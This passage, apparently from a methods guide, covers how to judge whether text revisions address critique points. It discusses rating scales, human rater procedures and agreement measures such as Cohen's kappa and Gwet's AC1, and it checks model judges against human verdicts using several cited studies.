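The experiments don't justify a general preference for either kind of scale, so the choice should depend on who will use the verdicts. For a benchmark score or a comparison of models, yes/no is the better default. The evaluator should split the critique first, word each question so that a half-met request clearly counts as a yes or a no, and tell raters which it is. For the recall notice, the evaluator would write "three sentences is a no" next to the question about the apology. Examples also help model judges. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement with the experts rose by one to four points.

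A middle level is worth adding when someone will use it, such as a writer who receives the verdicts or a developer who wants to train on partial fixes. It should mean only that the revision partly met a single request, and missing evidence should have a separate label. Scales with four or more levels suit judgments of how much a revision improved the text, as in the essay study, but each level then needs examples from the kind of writer being judged.

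If it isn't clear who will use the verdicts, the evaluator can collect yes, partly and no and merge them into yes/no later, as *DRBench Pro* does. An evaluator who collects only yes and no would have to judge the revision again to find out which points were partly addressed. The merged rate may still differ from the one that yes/no questions would have produced, because some raters who chose "partly" would have said yes if forced to choose. The evaluator should therefore decide whether "partly" counts as yes or no before seeing any results, and publish the count for each label so that readers who would count it differently can work out their own rate.

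## Collecting human verdicts and measuring agreement

If only one person rates a revision, evaluators can't tell whether another careful reader would have reached different verdicts. Evaluators also test model judges against human verdicts, so mistakes in those verdicts can make a good judge look bad. Reliable verdicts depend mostly on practical decisions, such as what to show raters on screen and who settles disputes.

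### What raters see and what stays hidden

A rater needs the critique point in the critic's own words, the question the evaluator made from it, and the whole revision. The rater also needs the original draft to give graded verdicts and to spot points that the draft already met.

Marking the differences between the two versions helps raters. In the essay study, Li and colleagues had raters run each pair of drafts through Microsoft Word's "Compare Documents" feature, which highlighted what the pupil had added, deleted or modified, before turning to the scoring guide. Yen and colleagues gave their annotators, which were language models, a line-by-line comparison along with the task, the grading criteria and the earlier attempts and feedback. The same procedure would suit people just as well. However, highlighting draws attention to what changed, and the answer to a critique point may be in a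 sentence that stayed the same. Raters should look for the answer in a clean copy first and then use the marked copy as a check.

Showing raters only extracts is riskier. For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5 select the paragraphs relevant to each complaint from the original paper and its revision, and two co-authors judged the paired paragraphs. This saved the two raters from comparing 22 pairs of papers in full, but they could not have known if the revising agent had addressed a complaint in a paragraph that GPT-5 did not select.

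Raters should not know who or what wrote the revision, whether the reviser had seen the critique, or what verdicts others gave. Yen and colleagues hid the model's identity, the run and all verdicts. They also put at most one revision from each series of attempts into a batch, presumably to keep a verdict on one attempt from influencing the next. Revisers often attach a note such as "I've shortened the apology as you asked", which can reveal who wrote the revision and leads the rater to expect a shorter apology. Customers will never read that note, so the evaluator should remove it before rating starts.

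For each verdict, the rater should copy out the passage that decided it. Yen and colleagues required this and confirmed that all 2,029 quotations appeared word for word in the revised attempts. Invented quotations are less of a concern with human raters, so the main benefit is that the rater has to find the passage and a third person can later see the basis for the verdict. A genuine quotation can still fail to support the verdict. A "no" often leaves nothing to quote, in which case the rater can copy the nearest attempt or write "nothing found". For the recall notice, the rater would quote all three sentences of the apology and write "nothing found" for the point about where to look for the batch number.

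### From the pilot to the final verdicts

Raters should try the questions on a small sample before rating the full set. In the code-review study, two authors worked through nine comments together, three from each source. Sun and colleagues learned from those nine that a yes or no would not work, because some comments contained no usable suggestion and others contained several, so they designed their six labels. One author and a graduate student from outside the team then rated the remaining 141 comments independently.

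Other researchers test agreement before raters label the full set. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), raters classified teachers' comments on student drafts. They labeled all 100 comments only after pilot rounds in which they reached a kappa of 0.68 on 40 comments. Yen and colleagues had two models label 68 revisions from a separate set of tasks, rewrote the instructions where the models disagreed, and froze them before anyone labeled the main set. If the instructions change after that, early and late verdicts mean different things. Researchers may also be tempted to adjust the definition of "addressed" once they see results.

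Ideally two people rate every point, as in the code-review study. Many projects lack the resources for this and double-rate only a sample. Li and colleagues had two raters for 90 of the 600 essay pairs, so only one person scored each of the other 510. The sample should be random and spread over the whole project, because raters' standards drift. In the essay study, a rater who had helped write the scoring guide trained a second rater, who later trained a third. Agreement was about the same in both phases. But the later phase probably compared the second and third raters, who could have drifted together from what the first rater intended.

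One simple extra check is to have raters judge a few points twice without telling them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions, which made it possible to measure each rater's consistency, though the raters may have known about the repeats. Five questions are too few for a precise measurement, but a rater who can't reproduce their own verdicts is unlikely to agree with other raters.

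Someone then has to settle the disagreements. Sun and colleagues had a third author either choose one of the two labels or make a new judgment. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), which concerns benchmark problems in mathematical optimization, a third expert reads the two reviews without the reviewers' names. Removing the names is a good idea when one rater is senior to the other. The third person should see both quotations, because many disputes end once someone points to a sentence that one rater missed.

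Evaluators should calculate agreement before raters see each other's verdicts. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered questions and then revised either their own answers or someone else's, and agreement rose on all three tasks. The answers also improved, but raters can come to agree simply because one of them gives in.

### When a rater doesn't know

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked two in-house raters, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, whether revised answers had addressed the feedback. The written guidelines allowed only yes or no, but the raters marked 16 of 110 answers with planted errors and 2 of 65 answers from real conversations as "unfamiliar". Rating forms should include an "unfamiliar" option from the start, because raters without one may guess.

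"Unfamiliar" differs from the "uncertain" label in the code-review study, which marks points where the evidence is missing for everyone. A point that is unfamiliar to one rater may be easy for another, so the evaluator should pass it on. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left these points out when they calculated kappa. That probably makes the remaining verdicts look more reliable than the full set would have, since points a rater can't judge tend to be hard.

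In a related task, raters checked whether the planted errors really made an answer wrong. The guidelines let them look up facts. They could use a language model to find a source, but they could not use one to decide whether the answer was correct. The same rule would work well for revisions, particularly when the verdicts will be used to test a model.

Even a specialist can't answer some questions. Under the guidelines, raters had to answer "no" if a revision fixed the problem but badly damaged something else. The raters reported that they could not rule out new faults, given the range of subjects and the amount of detail. A "yes" in this study therefore means that the revision fixed the problem and the rater noticed no serious damage. Asking about new faults separately is better because it keeps doubts about the rest of a long answer from affecting the verdict on the point.

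Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked people to choose the better of two whole answers, but found this too difficult to do at scale because the answers were long and the raters lost track of small details. Point-by-point verdicts are at least easier, because the rater knows what to look for.

### Who should rate

Only the person who wrote a critique knows whether "make it clearer" referred to, say, the instructions for returning a kettle. But critics may fail a revision for ignoring requests they meant to make and never wrote down, or pass a half-finished repair because they can fill in the rest themselves. It is safest to have critics explain their points before anyone sees the revision, then have other people rate it.

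An expert is necessary when the verdict depends on whether a repair is correct. Anyone can see that a programmer has replaced one comparison operator with another, but telling whether the new one is right takes some knowledge. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged criticisms of Nature-family papers in their own fields, and a second scientist independently rated 908 of them. Few projects can pay for that. An expert who thinks a request was silly may also be too forgiving when the reviser ignores it.

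Having an outsider apply the guidelines is a good test of them, because two co-authors who have discussed a project for months may agree based on shared assumptions that the guidelines don't state. The code-review study's agreement between an author and an outside student is therefore more convincing than agreement between two authors would have been. In *LLM-REVal*, both raters were co-authors. An outsider would also be the best rater for the recall notice, since its readers will be outsiders too.

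None of these studies had critics, experts and outsiders judge the same revisions, so nobody knows how much the choice of rater changes the results. A reasonable default is two raters who know the subject, at least one of whom had no part in writing the critique or the guidelines.

### What happens when both raters must agree

In *LLM-REVal*, the two co-authors independently judged 117 complaints, and Li, Gu and colleagues counted a complaint as improved only if both raters said so. Under this rule, 81 complaints (69%) improved. The paper gives no agreement figure for these verdicts, so the raters could have disagreed on anywhere from none to all of the other 36 complaints. If one "yes" were enough, the share counted as improved could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

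The rule turns every disagreement into a "no", which prevents many false positives but creates false negatives. Suppose that each rater gets 90% of verdicts right and that their mistakes are independent. Both will pass an unaddressed point 1% of the time and an addressed point 81% of the time. If the revisions had really addressed 100 of the 117 complaints, two such raters would both pass about 81, which happens to be the count in *LLM-REVal*. One rater would pass about 92. In practice, raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult points, so the loss is usually smaller. Requiring a third rater to agree would lower the count further.

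Requiring both raters to agree that a point was addressed makes sense when false positives are the greater danger. Li, Gu and colleagues wanted to show that revision had improved the papers, and this strict rule made that harder. The rule is a poor way to compare revisers who received different critiques, because vague points produce more disagreements and every disagreement counts against the reviser. The best solution is to publish how often the raters both said yes, both said no, or disagreed, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

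### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of points on which two raters give the same verdict. But raters can agree by chance. Two people who say "yes" to almost every point will agree most of the time even if neither reads the revision.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For yes/no verdicts, C is the product of the two raters' shares of "yes" plus the product of their shares of "no". Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

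Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious, which is wrong for a scale from 0 to 3. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one, and a gap of three counts nine times as much. Labels such as "uncertain" or "unfamiliar" have no place in the order, so the evaluator has to leave those points out of the calculation and report how many there were.

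Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends it because it allows any number of raters, missing verdicts, and both ordered and unordered labels. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* needed this flexibility because it aimed for five people per item and sometimes got only four usable answers. With two raters, yes/no verdicts and nothing missing, alpha is almost identical to kappa.

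Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance differently. For yes/no verdicts from two raters:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the average of the two raters' shares of "yes" verdicts. When nearly all verdicts are "yes", this C is close to 0, whereas the C in kappa is close to 1. A related measure, AC2, adds weights for ordered scales.

| Verdicts | Suitable measure |
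|---|---|
| Yes/no, two raters | Kappa |
| Yes/no, with nearly all points getting the same verdict | Kappa and AC1, with the counts behind them |
| Yes/partly/no or 0 to 3, two raters | Quadratic weighted kappa |
| Labels without a clear order, two raters | Kappa |
| Three or more raters, or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha |

Raw agreement should appear next to any of these, because it is the only one that most readers can interpret directly.

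### What lopsided labels do to the figures

Good revisers address most points, so "yes" verdicts often far outnumber "no" verdicts. In each row below, two raters judge 100 points and agree on 90. Of the 10 points they disagree on, each rater says "yes" to five and "no" to the other five.

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
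| 88 | 2 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the top row, each rater says "yes" to 50 points. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

With 88 joint yeses, each rater says "yes" to 93 points. Chance agreement rises to 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.89.

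These figures measure different things. The raw agreement of 90% means a second rater would confirm nine verdicts out of ten. The kappa of 0.23 means the raters rarely agree on which points were unaddressed. Each said "no" seven times, but they agreed on only two of those points. The AC1 of 0.89 mostly reflects their agreement on the many points that were addressed.

Which figure matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Both raters judged that 93% of the points were addressed, so their disagreements cancel out if the evaluator only wants the overall rate. A developer who wants a list of the points the model failed to address would get a very different list from each rater.

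Researchers disagree about whether AC1 solves the problem or hides it. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), a study of how models judge search results, uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa collapses toward zero when nearly every document gets the same label. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of detecting seizures in newborns, found that when one class outnumbered the other by more than ten to one, AC1 stayed above 0.90 even if every case in the smaller class was wrong, while kappa fell to zero.

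The bottom row of the table shows the same weakness with critique points. The raters never agree on a "no", yet AC1 is slightly higher before rounding than in the row above. People usually want to find the unaddressed points, so an evaluator shouldn't report AC1 alone.

The choice of agreement measure can change how strong a result sounds. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), three model judges decided whether texts matched the factual account of an event. The judges agreed about 78% of the time, and one label made up about 78% of all the labels they gave. The paper reports an AC1 of 0.656 and calls it substantial. A kappa calculated from the same two percentages would be about 0.36.

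Kappa can stay high when labels are lopsided if the raters agree about the rare cases. In *From Geometric Labels to Semantic Understanding of Indoor Building Components* (2026), two groups of reviewers checked 800 machine-written descriptions for errors. Each group passed about 94% of them, a more lopsided split than the 93% in the example. Kappa was still 0.874, because both groups wanted corrections to 41 of the 52 descriptions that at least one group flagged.

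Kappa becomes unstable when one label is rare. In the example with 88 joint yeses, if the raters had agreed on "no" for two of the ten points they split on, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. The same change in the balanced example would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.84. James recommends reporting a confidence interval (a range of plausible values), which would make this instability obvious.

Kappa also depends on the share of points that were addressed, even if the raters are equally careful. Two raters who each independently mislabel 5% of points would reach a kappa of 0.81 if half the points were addressed, but only 0.53 if 93% were. The usual descriptions of kappa values as "moderate" or "substantial" don't account for this, and James notes that researchers don't universally accept the cutoffs. An evaluator can't conclude from a lower kappa that one project had worse raters than another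 without comparing the label counts.

### How well people agree about revisions

The essay and code-review studies give the most direct evidence, since their raters judged whether real revisions followed real feedback. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives less direct but useful evidence from models' replies to users who challenge an answer. Two experts independently labeled whether each reply maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim.

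| What people judged | Labels | Double-rated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to AI comments on a whole file | 6 | 47 | Not reported | 0.67 |
| Response to AI comments on a specific block | 6 | 47 | Not reported | 0.73 |
| Response to human code-review comments | 6 | 47 | Not reported | 0.76 |
| Essay revisions, first phase | 4 | 60 | 82% | 0.74 (weighted) |
| Essay revisions, second phase | 4 | 30 | 83% | 0.75 (weighted) |
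| Change in a model's claim | 4 | 100 | 69% | 0.54 |

These figures are respectable for verdicts of this kind, but the samples are small. The 83% agreement in the second phase of the essay study represents 25 of 30 pairs, and two more disagreements would have lowered it to 77%.

The code-review kappas understate how much easier the human comments were to judge. Raters labeled most of those comments "fully addressed", which makes chance agreement high. The kappas and final label shares suggest raw agreement of about 91% for human comments (roughly 4 disagreements out of 47) and 78% for whole-file AI comments (roughly 10 out of 47).

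The weighted kappas in the essay study are a little worse than they look, because a figure of 0.74 implies that some of the disagreements were by two levels or more. If the double-rated essays had about the same spread of scores as the full set, and every disagreement had been by a single level, weighted kappa would have been close to 0.9. One rater may have thought a pupil never tried to follow the feedback while the other saw at least a slight improvement. Li and colleagues don't break down the disagreements, though those pairs would be the most useful to read when revising the scoring guide.

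Don-Yehiya and colleagues also report kappas for their verification, but these appear to compare the model judge with people. They don't show how well the two human raters agreed with each other.

### Where disagreement comes from

Vague critique points are one cause of disagreement between raters. The code-review results fit this explanation, because agreement was lowest for the whole-file AI comments, which were the vaguest and the most likely to bundle several suggestions. Raters judging a vague comment must decide what it asks for and then whether the revision did it, and they can differ at either step. More rater training won't help much, so the evaluator needs to split the comment, ask the critic to clarify it, or drop it.

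Raters may also disagree because they differ in expertise, and in these cases one of them is right. A specialist may notice that a revised formula still has the wrong sign, while a generalist sees only that the formula changed and answers "yes". A majority vote among three raters would then give the wrong verdict if two of them were generalists who missed the error. For technical points, the person who settles disputes should know the subject, and an "unfamiliar" from one rater shouldn't cancel a confident verdict from another.

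Even raters who understand both the critique and the subject can differ on how much change is enough. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the experts agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply contained an explicit apology (kappa 0.91), but much less on whether it had changed its claim (kappa 0.54). When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified", and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa for claim change rose to 0.67. Kappa corrects for the extra chance agreement that merging creates, so the increase suggests that many disagreements were about the degree of change.

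Numerical scales leave even more room for personal standards. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026), people scored replies to hateful and false posts on several qualities, and kappa never exceeded 0.348 for any quality. The researchers suspect some raters treated all the favorable scores as equivalent. They had already excluded four people who used only one or two of the available scores.

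The quotations help distinguish these causes. If two raters quote different passages, or one writes "nothing found", somebody probably missed something, and showing both raters everything that was quoted should settle it. If they quote the same passage and still disagree, the cause is more likely the standard or a gap in one rater's knowledge. Asking each rater for a one-sentence reason usually reveals which.

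Two raters who disagree about whether the three-sentence apology is a "partly" or a "no" should agree once the evaluator adds the missing rule to the question and they judge it again. No rule can settle whether the notice is clear unless the critic says what was unclear, so the accurate record of that disagreement is one yes and one no.

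## Setting up a model judge and checking it against people

Two raters can carefully judge a few hundred points, but a benchmark may need a hundred thousand verdicts. Chen and colleagues graded research reports against almost 4,900 criteria. For every question, they graded a first report and three different revisions from each of five agents, which required about 98,000 verdicts in the main experiment alone. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model, as the judge. An evaluator who uses a model judge has to design its prompt and then check how often people would reach the same verdicts.

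### One point per call or the whole list

Chen and colleagues give the judge one criterion per call, and Thakkar and colleagues give it one feedback item per call. Yen and colleagues have their judge assess all the requests in a feedback message together. The code-review study by Sun and colleagues falls in between, since its judge considers all the suggestions in one comment and returns a single label for the comment.

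Each team used only one arrangement, so their results can't show which is more accurate. The argument for separate calls is that a judge given a long list may skim it, or may mark a hard point yes because it has just marked several easy ones yes. But with separate calls, the judge has to reread the whole text for every point. Reports from Perplexity's research agent average about 9,450 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), and the questions from one of Chen and colleagues' sources have about 26 criteria each. Grading one such report with separate calls therefore means reading about 240,000 tokens.

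Separate calls cost almost nothing for a text as short as the recall notice. For long documents, the evaluator can grade a sample both ways and, if the verdicts barely change, judge the whole list in one call.

Judges may do worse when they have to weigh several requests at once. In the essay study, GPT-4 agreed with people least often about pupils whose feedback told them both to add detail and to explain their evidence, and Li and colleagues suggest that the double task was the reason. But the other two groups also received two pieces of advice each, so this can't be the whole explanation.

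### What the judge should read

Chen and colleagues use two judge prompts. For feedback on content, the judge receives the question, the new report and one criterion, but not the earlier report. For feedback on formatting, it receives the feedback and both versions of the report. This makes sense, because a reader can tell from the new report alone whether it covers a topic, but needs the earlier version to tell whether the revision added subheadings.

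The wording of a question usually determines whether the judge needs to see the draft as well as the revision. The judge can answer "Is the apology one sentence long?" from the revised notice alone, but it also needs the draft to answer "Is the apology shorter?"

If an evaluator grades two versions separately and then compares the verdicts, an inconsistent judge may give the same paragraph a 1 in the first report and a 0.5 in the second, and the break rate will include a loss that never happened. Some of Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that such errors are not a large part of their result. When they simply told an agent built by LangChain to reflect on its report and revise it, 8.5% of the criteria it had covered scored lower afterwards. That 8.5% includes any real losses, so inconsistency probably explains little of the 24% to 39% that the same agent broke after user feedback. Grading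 an unchanged report twice, with small differences in the surrounding text, would test this more directly.

The judge should also know at least as much about the problem as the critic does. In the planted-error study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the judge the most explicit version of the feedback, which explained how to fix the error, even when the revising model saw only a vague complaint such as "Wrong." Otherwise the judge would have had to find the error itself, and might have passed a revision that changed the wrong thing. If the critic of the recall notice had written only "the date is wrong", the evaluator would need to get the right date from the critic and put it in the judge's prompt.

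Replacing the critique with something else is risky, though. Chen and colleagues' content judge grades against the original criterion, but the agent saw only the simulated user's message. If the message left out part of the criterion, an agent could follow the message fully and still fail.

### Evidence before the verdict

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a reason can only influence the verdict if it comes first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ask for five things in a fixed order:

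1. One sentence on what the user wanted changed.
2. A step-by-step comparison of the original and revised answers.
3. A check for new faults.
4. A score from 1 to 5.
5. True or false: does the revision address the feedback?

For the kettle apology, the judge would write that the critic wanted one sentence, that the revision cut the draft from five sentences to three, and that nothing else broke. It would probably give a score of 3, which the prompt defines as addressing some of the feedback but missing key parts. The final true-or-false answer is harder to predict because the prompt doesn't define which scores count as true. A judge could reasonably answer "true" for one revision that scored a 3 and "false" for another.

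The evaluator can avoid this by dropping the score, or by having a program convert it to yes or no at a fixed cutoff. Yen and colleagues similarly use a program to turn the judge's labels for single requests into a label for the whole revision. As with human raters, the check for new faults belongs in a separate column.

It is unclear how much the written reasoning improves accuracy. In the essay study, GPT-4 matched the human score exactly for 52.0% of the 600 revisions when the prompt contained only the task, the scoring guide and the two drafts. Li and colleagues then added a worked example for each kind of feedback, with a human rater's reasons, and told GPT-4 to give reasons before scoring. Exact agreement rose to 54.5%, or 15 more revisions, and weighted kappa stayed at 0.60. GPT-4 is an old model, and many newer ones reason before answering even without being told to. A better reason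 to ask for written evidence is that a person can check it.

The scoring guide's content mattered far more than asking for reasons. The guide in the version that reached 54.5% included the typical revision patterns for each score. In a third version, Li and colleagues replaced these patterns with a three-step procedure based on how the human raters had reasoned. They kept one example per kind of feedback and still asked for reasons first. Exact agreement fell to 36.3%.

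The fall was uneven:

| What the feedback told pupils to do | Concrete patterns | Abstract steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add evidence and details | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Add details and explain the evidence | 50.2% | 30.7% |
| Explain the evidence and connect it to the argument | 53.2% | 30.8% |

A model judge can spot a new piece of evidence with little guidance, but it needs more to decide whether two extra sentences amount to an explanation. A general instruction to check whether the revision "improved" the essay doesn't provide that guidance, so the prompt should describe what counts as a yes and what counts as a no for the point in question. A procedure that works for trained raters may not work for a model, because the raters had seen hundreds of essays and knew what each step meant in practice.

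### Splitting the work into stages

Sun and colleagues split the job between two models. GPT-4.1 first decides whether a code-review comment contains usable suggestions and lists them. If it finds any, o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, compares the list with the later code changes.

They chose this pair after testing models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in April and May 2025, running each model five times. General-purpose models did best at the first stage and reasoning models at the second. This is plausible, since the first stage is mostly reading comprehension and the second requires tracing what a change does.

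However, the stage scores are a poor guide to the best combination. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest second-stage accuracy at 95.4%, against 92.4% for o3-mini, yet the best pair used o3-mini. This may be partly because each model's second-stage score covered only the comments it had correctly accepted as usable at the first stage. Models that accepted different comments were therefore scored on different sets, and a model that wrongly rejected the hardest comments would have been scored on an easier set. Choosing a pipeline by its final verdicts is safer.

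Errors can also accumulate across stages. If the first model rejects a usable comment, the second never receives it, and the programmer gets no credit for acting on it. But the evaluator can measure each stage separately to find out which one needs work, which is difficult when one prompt does everything.

Some stages don't need a model. Sun and colleagues needed only a file comparison to mark the 3,691 comments on unchanged files as not addressed. A program could also check whether every affected batch number appears in the recall notice, and it would compare long strings of digits more reliably than a model.

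For the point about the apology, these choices lead to a short prompt that would contain the critic's words, the question "Is the apology one sentence long?", the rule that three sentences counts as a no, and the revised notice without the writer's covering note. The judge would copy out the apology, count its sentences, and then answer yes, no or "cannot tell". A separate call could check the notice for new faults.

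### How closely judges match people

Four of the revision studies compare a model judge with human verdicts:

| Study | Judge | Sample | Scale | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 222 feedback items on peer reviews | True/false | 92% accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4.1, then o3-mini | 150 code-review comments | Addressed, or anything else | 91.5% accuracy |
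| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | 600 essay revisions | 0 to 3 | 54.5% exact, weighted kappa 0.60 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, planted errors | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 revised answers | Yes/no | Kappa 0.81 |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, real conversations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 revised answers | Yes/no | Kappa 0.24 |

Converting the accuracies to kappas makes the results easier to compare. The counts from Thakkar and colleagues give a kappa of about 0.86. In the code-review sample, people labeled 71 of the 150 comments as addressed, so 91.5% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if the judge did so about as often. Three quite different judges reached kappas of 0.81 to 0.86 on yes/no verdicts about peer reviews, code and planted errors.

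Those figures are good compared with the code-review study, where pairs of human raters reached only 0.67 to 0.76. The comparison favors the judge, though, because the human raters were choosing among six labels and because the judge was matched against labels that a third person had settled, which contain fewer mistakes than one rater's first attempt.

GPT-4 did worse on the essays than the human raters, who matched each other more than 80% of the time. It gave some pupils credit for an attempt when the human rater saw none, mostly where the feedback asked for explanation. It also often gave a lower score to revisions that people scored as a 3. Both errors push scores toward the middle, so a school using GPT-4 would overestimate how many pupils tried to follow the advice and underestimate how many succeeded.

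Li and colleagues think the raters made allowances for the pupils' age. In one example, a pupil added a muddled but relevant explanation and some new evidence about pollution. The human rater gave the revision a 3 and GPT-4 gave it a 2. If the raters were judging by what is reasonable to expect from a ten-year-old, the scoring guide should have included that standard, because a model can't apply a standard it hasn't been given.

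These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. But newer judges are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest judge in the table, has both the lowest kappa and one of the highest. In *DRBench Pro*, the oldest of the three judges did best.

A model judge's reliability also depends on the kind of point it is judging. *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (Jourdan et al., 2025) compared automatic measures with people's judgments of revised scientific text. Language models were good at judging whether a revision had followed its instruction but struggled to judge whether it was correct. The most reliable approach combined a model judge with measures designed for the task. The weakness doesn't matter for a request like "cut this to one sentence", where the revision only has to follow the instruction. But when the request is "correct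 the formula", a judge that recognizes an attempted correction but can't check the mathematics will pass bad repairs.

### Why agreement fell on real feedback

The drop from 0.81 to 0.24 matters because most people who want a model judge want it for real critiques. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the same judge and prompt for both sets but don't analyze the difference. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right.

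Chance can explain only part of the gap between 0.24 and 0.81. With 63 answers, a kappa of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0 to 0.5 if the labels were fairly balanced. The interval around 0.81 would start at about 0.65.

Lopsided labels, which lower kappa, might explain more. The judge called 89% of the larger model's revisions successful when that model had real user feedback, but only 26% of the smaller model's revisions without feedback. If the 63 answers came evenly from all four combinations of model and feedback, about 60% would be yeses, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that people and the judge agreed on roughly 64% of the answers. If all the answers came from the larger model with feedback, the same kappa would mean about 85% agreement. At 64%, the judge would be nearly useless for single verdicts, while 85% would be tolerable for many purposes. The paper doesn't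 give the counts needed to work out the actual agreement.

A third explanation is that real feedback often doesn't contain enough information to check the repair. For the planted errors, the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback specified exactly what to check. Real users write "That is incorrect" or "Are you sure?", and the right response to the second may be to keep the answer and justify it. The rater and the judge each have to work out the correct answer themselves, and they may disagree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recognize this problem and treat the verdicts on real conversations as only an approximation.

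The raters and the judge also had different instructions for partial fixes. Under the raters' guidelines, a revision that meets one of two requests is a "no". The judge had to consider whether the feedback was "fully addressed, or only partially", but its prompt doesn't specify which answer a partial fix should get. This would hardly matter for planted errors, where one swapped word or missing step is either fixed or not, but it could matter a great deal for real users, who ask for several things at once.

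Finally, some of the feedback may not have suited the task. The researchers used a model to remove complaints that reflected only one user's taste. A person who checked 165 of the model's decisions found 7.3% wrong and couldn't judge another 6.7%. These cases are too few to account for the whole drop.

The third and fourth explanations seem most likely because they best fit the difference between the two sets. They would be easy to test, since the researchers had already classified the feedback by whether the user supplied a correction and could calculate agreement separately for each class. A second human rater would help even more. If two people also agreed poorly on these 63 answers, a better judge wouldn't solve the problem, because the critiques would be too unclear to judge.

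Until somebody does this, a high kappa on planted errors should count as evidence only that the judge can handle clear, single, correct critique points, not everything users might type.

### Weaknesses in the checks

Even the good figures need a closer look. Thakkar and colleagues report a false positive rate of 5.9% and a false negative rate of 0.9% for their judge. Both are shares of all 222 items. The underlying counts look like this:

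| | Judge: incorporated | Judge: not incorporated |
|---|---|---|
| People: incorporated | 130 | 2 |
| People: not incorporated | 13 | 77 |

People found that 90 items had not been incorporated, and the judge passed 13 of them (14%). An evaluator needs this rate to know how often the judge passes unaddressed feedback. The judge missed only 2 of the 132 incorporated items, so its mistakes were mostly lenient. These counts give an accuracy of 93%, slightly above the 92% in the paper.

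The researchers then re-examined the 15 disagreements and decided that the human labeler had been wrong in 10 of them. They conclude that the actual false positive rate is 2.25%, again as a share of all items. Some of those corrections are surely right, since people miss things in long reviews. But re-examining only the disagreements can raise the judge's score but never lower it. The labeler probably also made mistakes in cases where the judge agreed, and the researchers didn't check those.

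Sun and colleagues used the same 150 comments to choose their pair of models and to report its accuracy, so some of the winning pair's lead was probably luck and would not carry over to new comments. Two comments, or 1.3 percentage points, separated the top three models for the first stage.

They also report 97% accuracy across all 5,652 comments, but this counts the verdicts on 3,691 comments on unchanged files as correct by definition. Where the judge had to decide whether a change addressed the comment, they estimate 91.3% accuracy. The difference matters most for AI tools that review a whole file. The judge's overall accuracy on these tools' comments appears to be 99%, but that still leaves about 37 wrong verdicts, and the judge found only about 126 addressed comments. When few comments are addressed, overall accuracy can be high even if many of the "addressed" verdicts are wrong.

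The check by Chen and colleagues is weaker still. Two of the authors read the judge's verdicts on 30 criteria that it had scored as satisfied in the first report and broken in the revision, and recorded whether they agreed. They agreed with 95.0% of the verdicts on first reports and 96.7% of those on revisions, counting partial agreement as half.

People who see a verdict before forming their own tend to accept it, especially when checking it means searching a long report for a passage the judge may have missed. The raters were also authors with an interest in the result. A better design would have hidden the verdicts and asked the raters to score the reports themselves.

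Sampling broken criteria helps check whether the break rate came mostly from an inconsistent judge. If it had, the raters would have found many mistakes in the sample, but they found few. However, the sample contains no criteria that the judge scored as newly satisfied, so the 95% figure can't support the paper's other main finding, that agents follow more than 90% of the feedback they receive. That second figure could be too high because Chen and colleagues chose feedback targets from criteria that the judge had scored as unmet. If the judge had missed a passage in the first report, it might detect the passage the second time, and this would count as a repair by the agent.

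Yen and colleagues used two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and a Sonnet model, instead of human labelers. The two models agreed with a kappa of 0.73, but only 0.53 on the specialist reasoning tasks. A Claude Opus model, from the same line as one of the two labelers, settled the disagreements in a third pass. They acknowledge that the labels are not human annotations and that three of the models under test are also Claude models.

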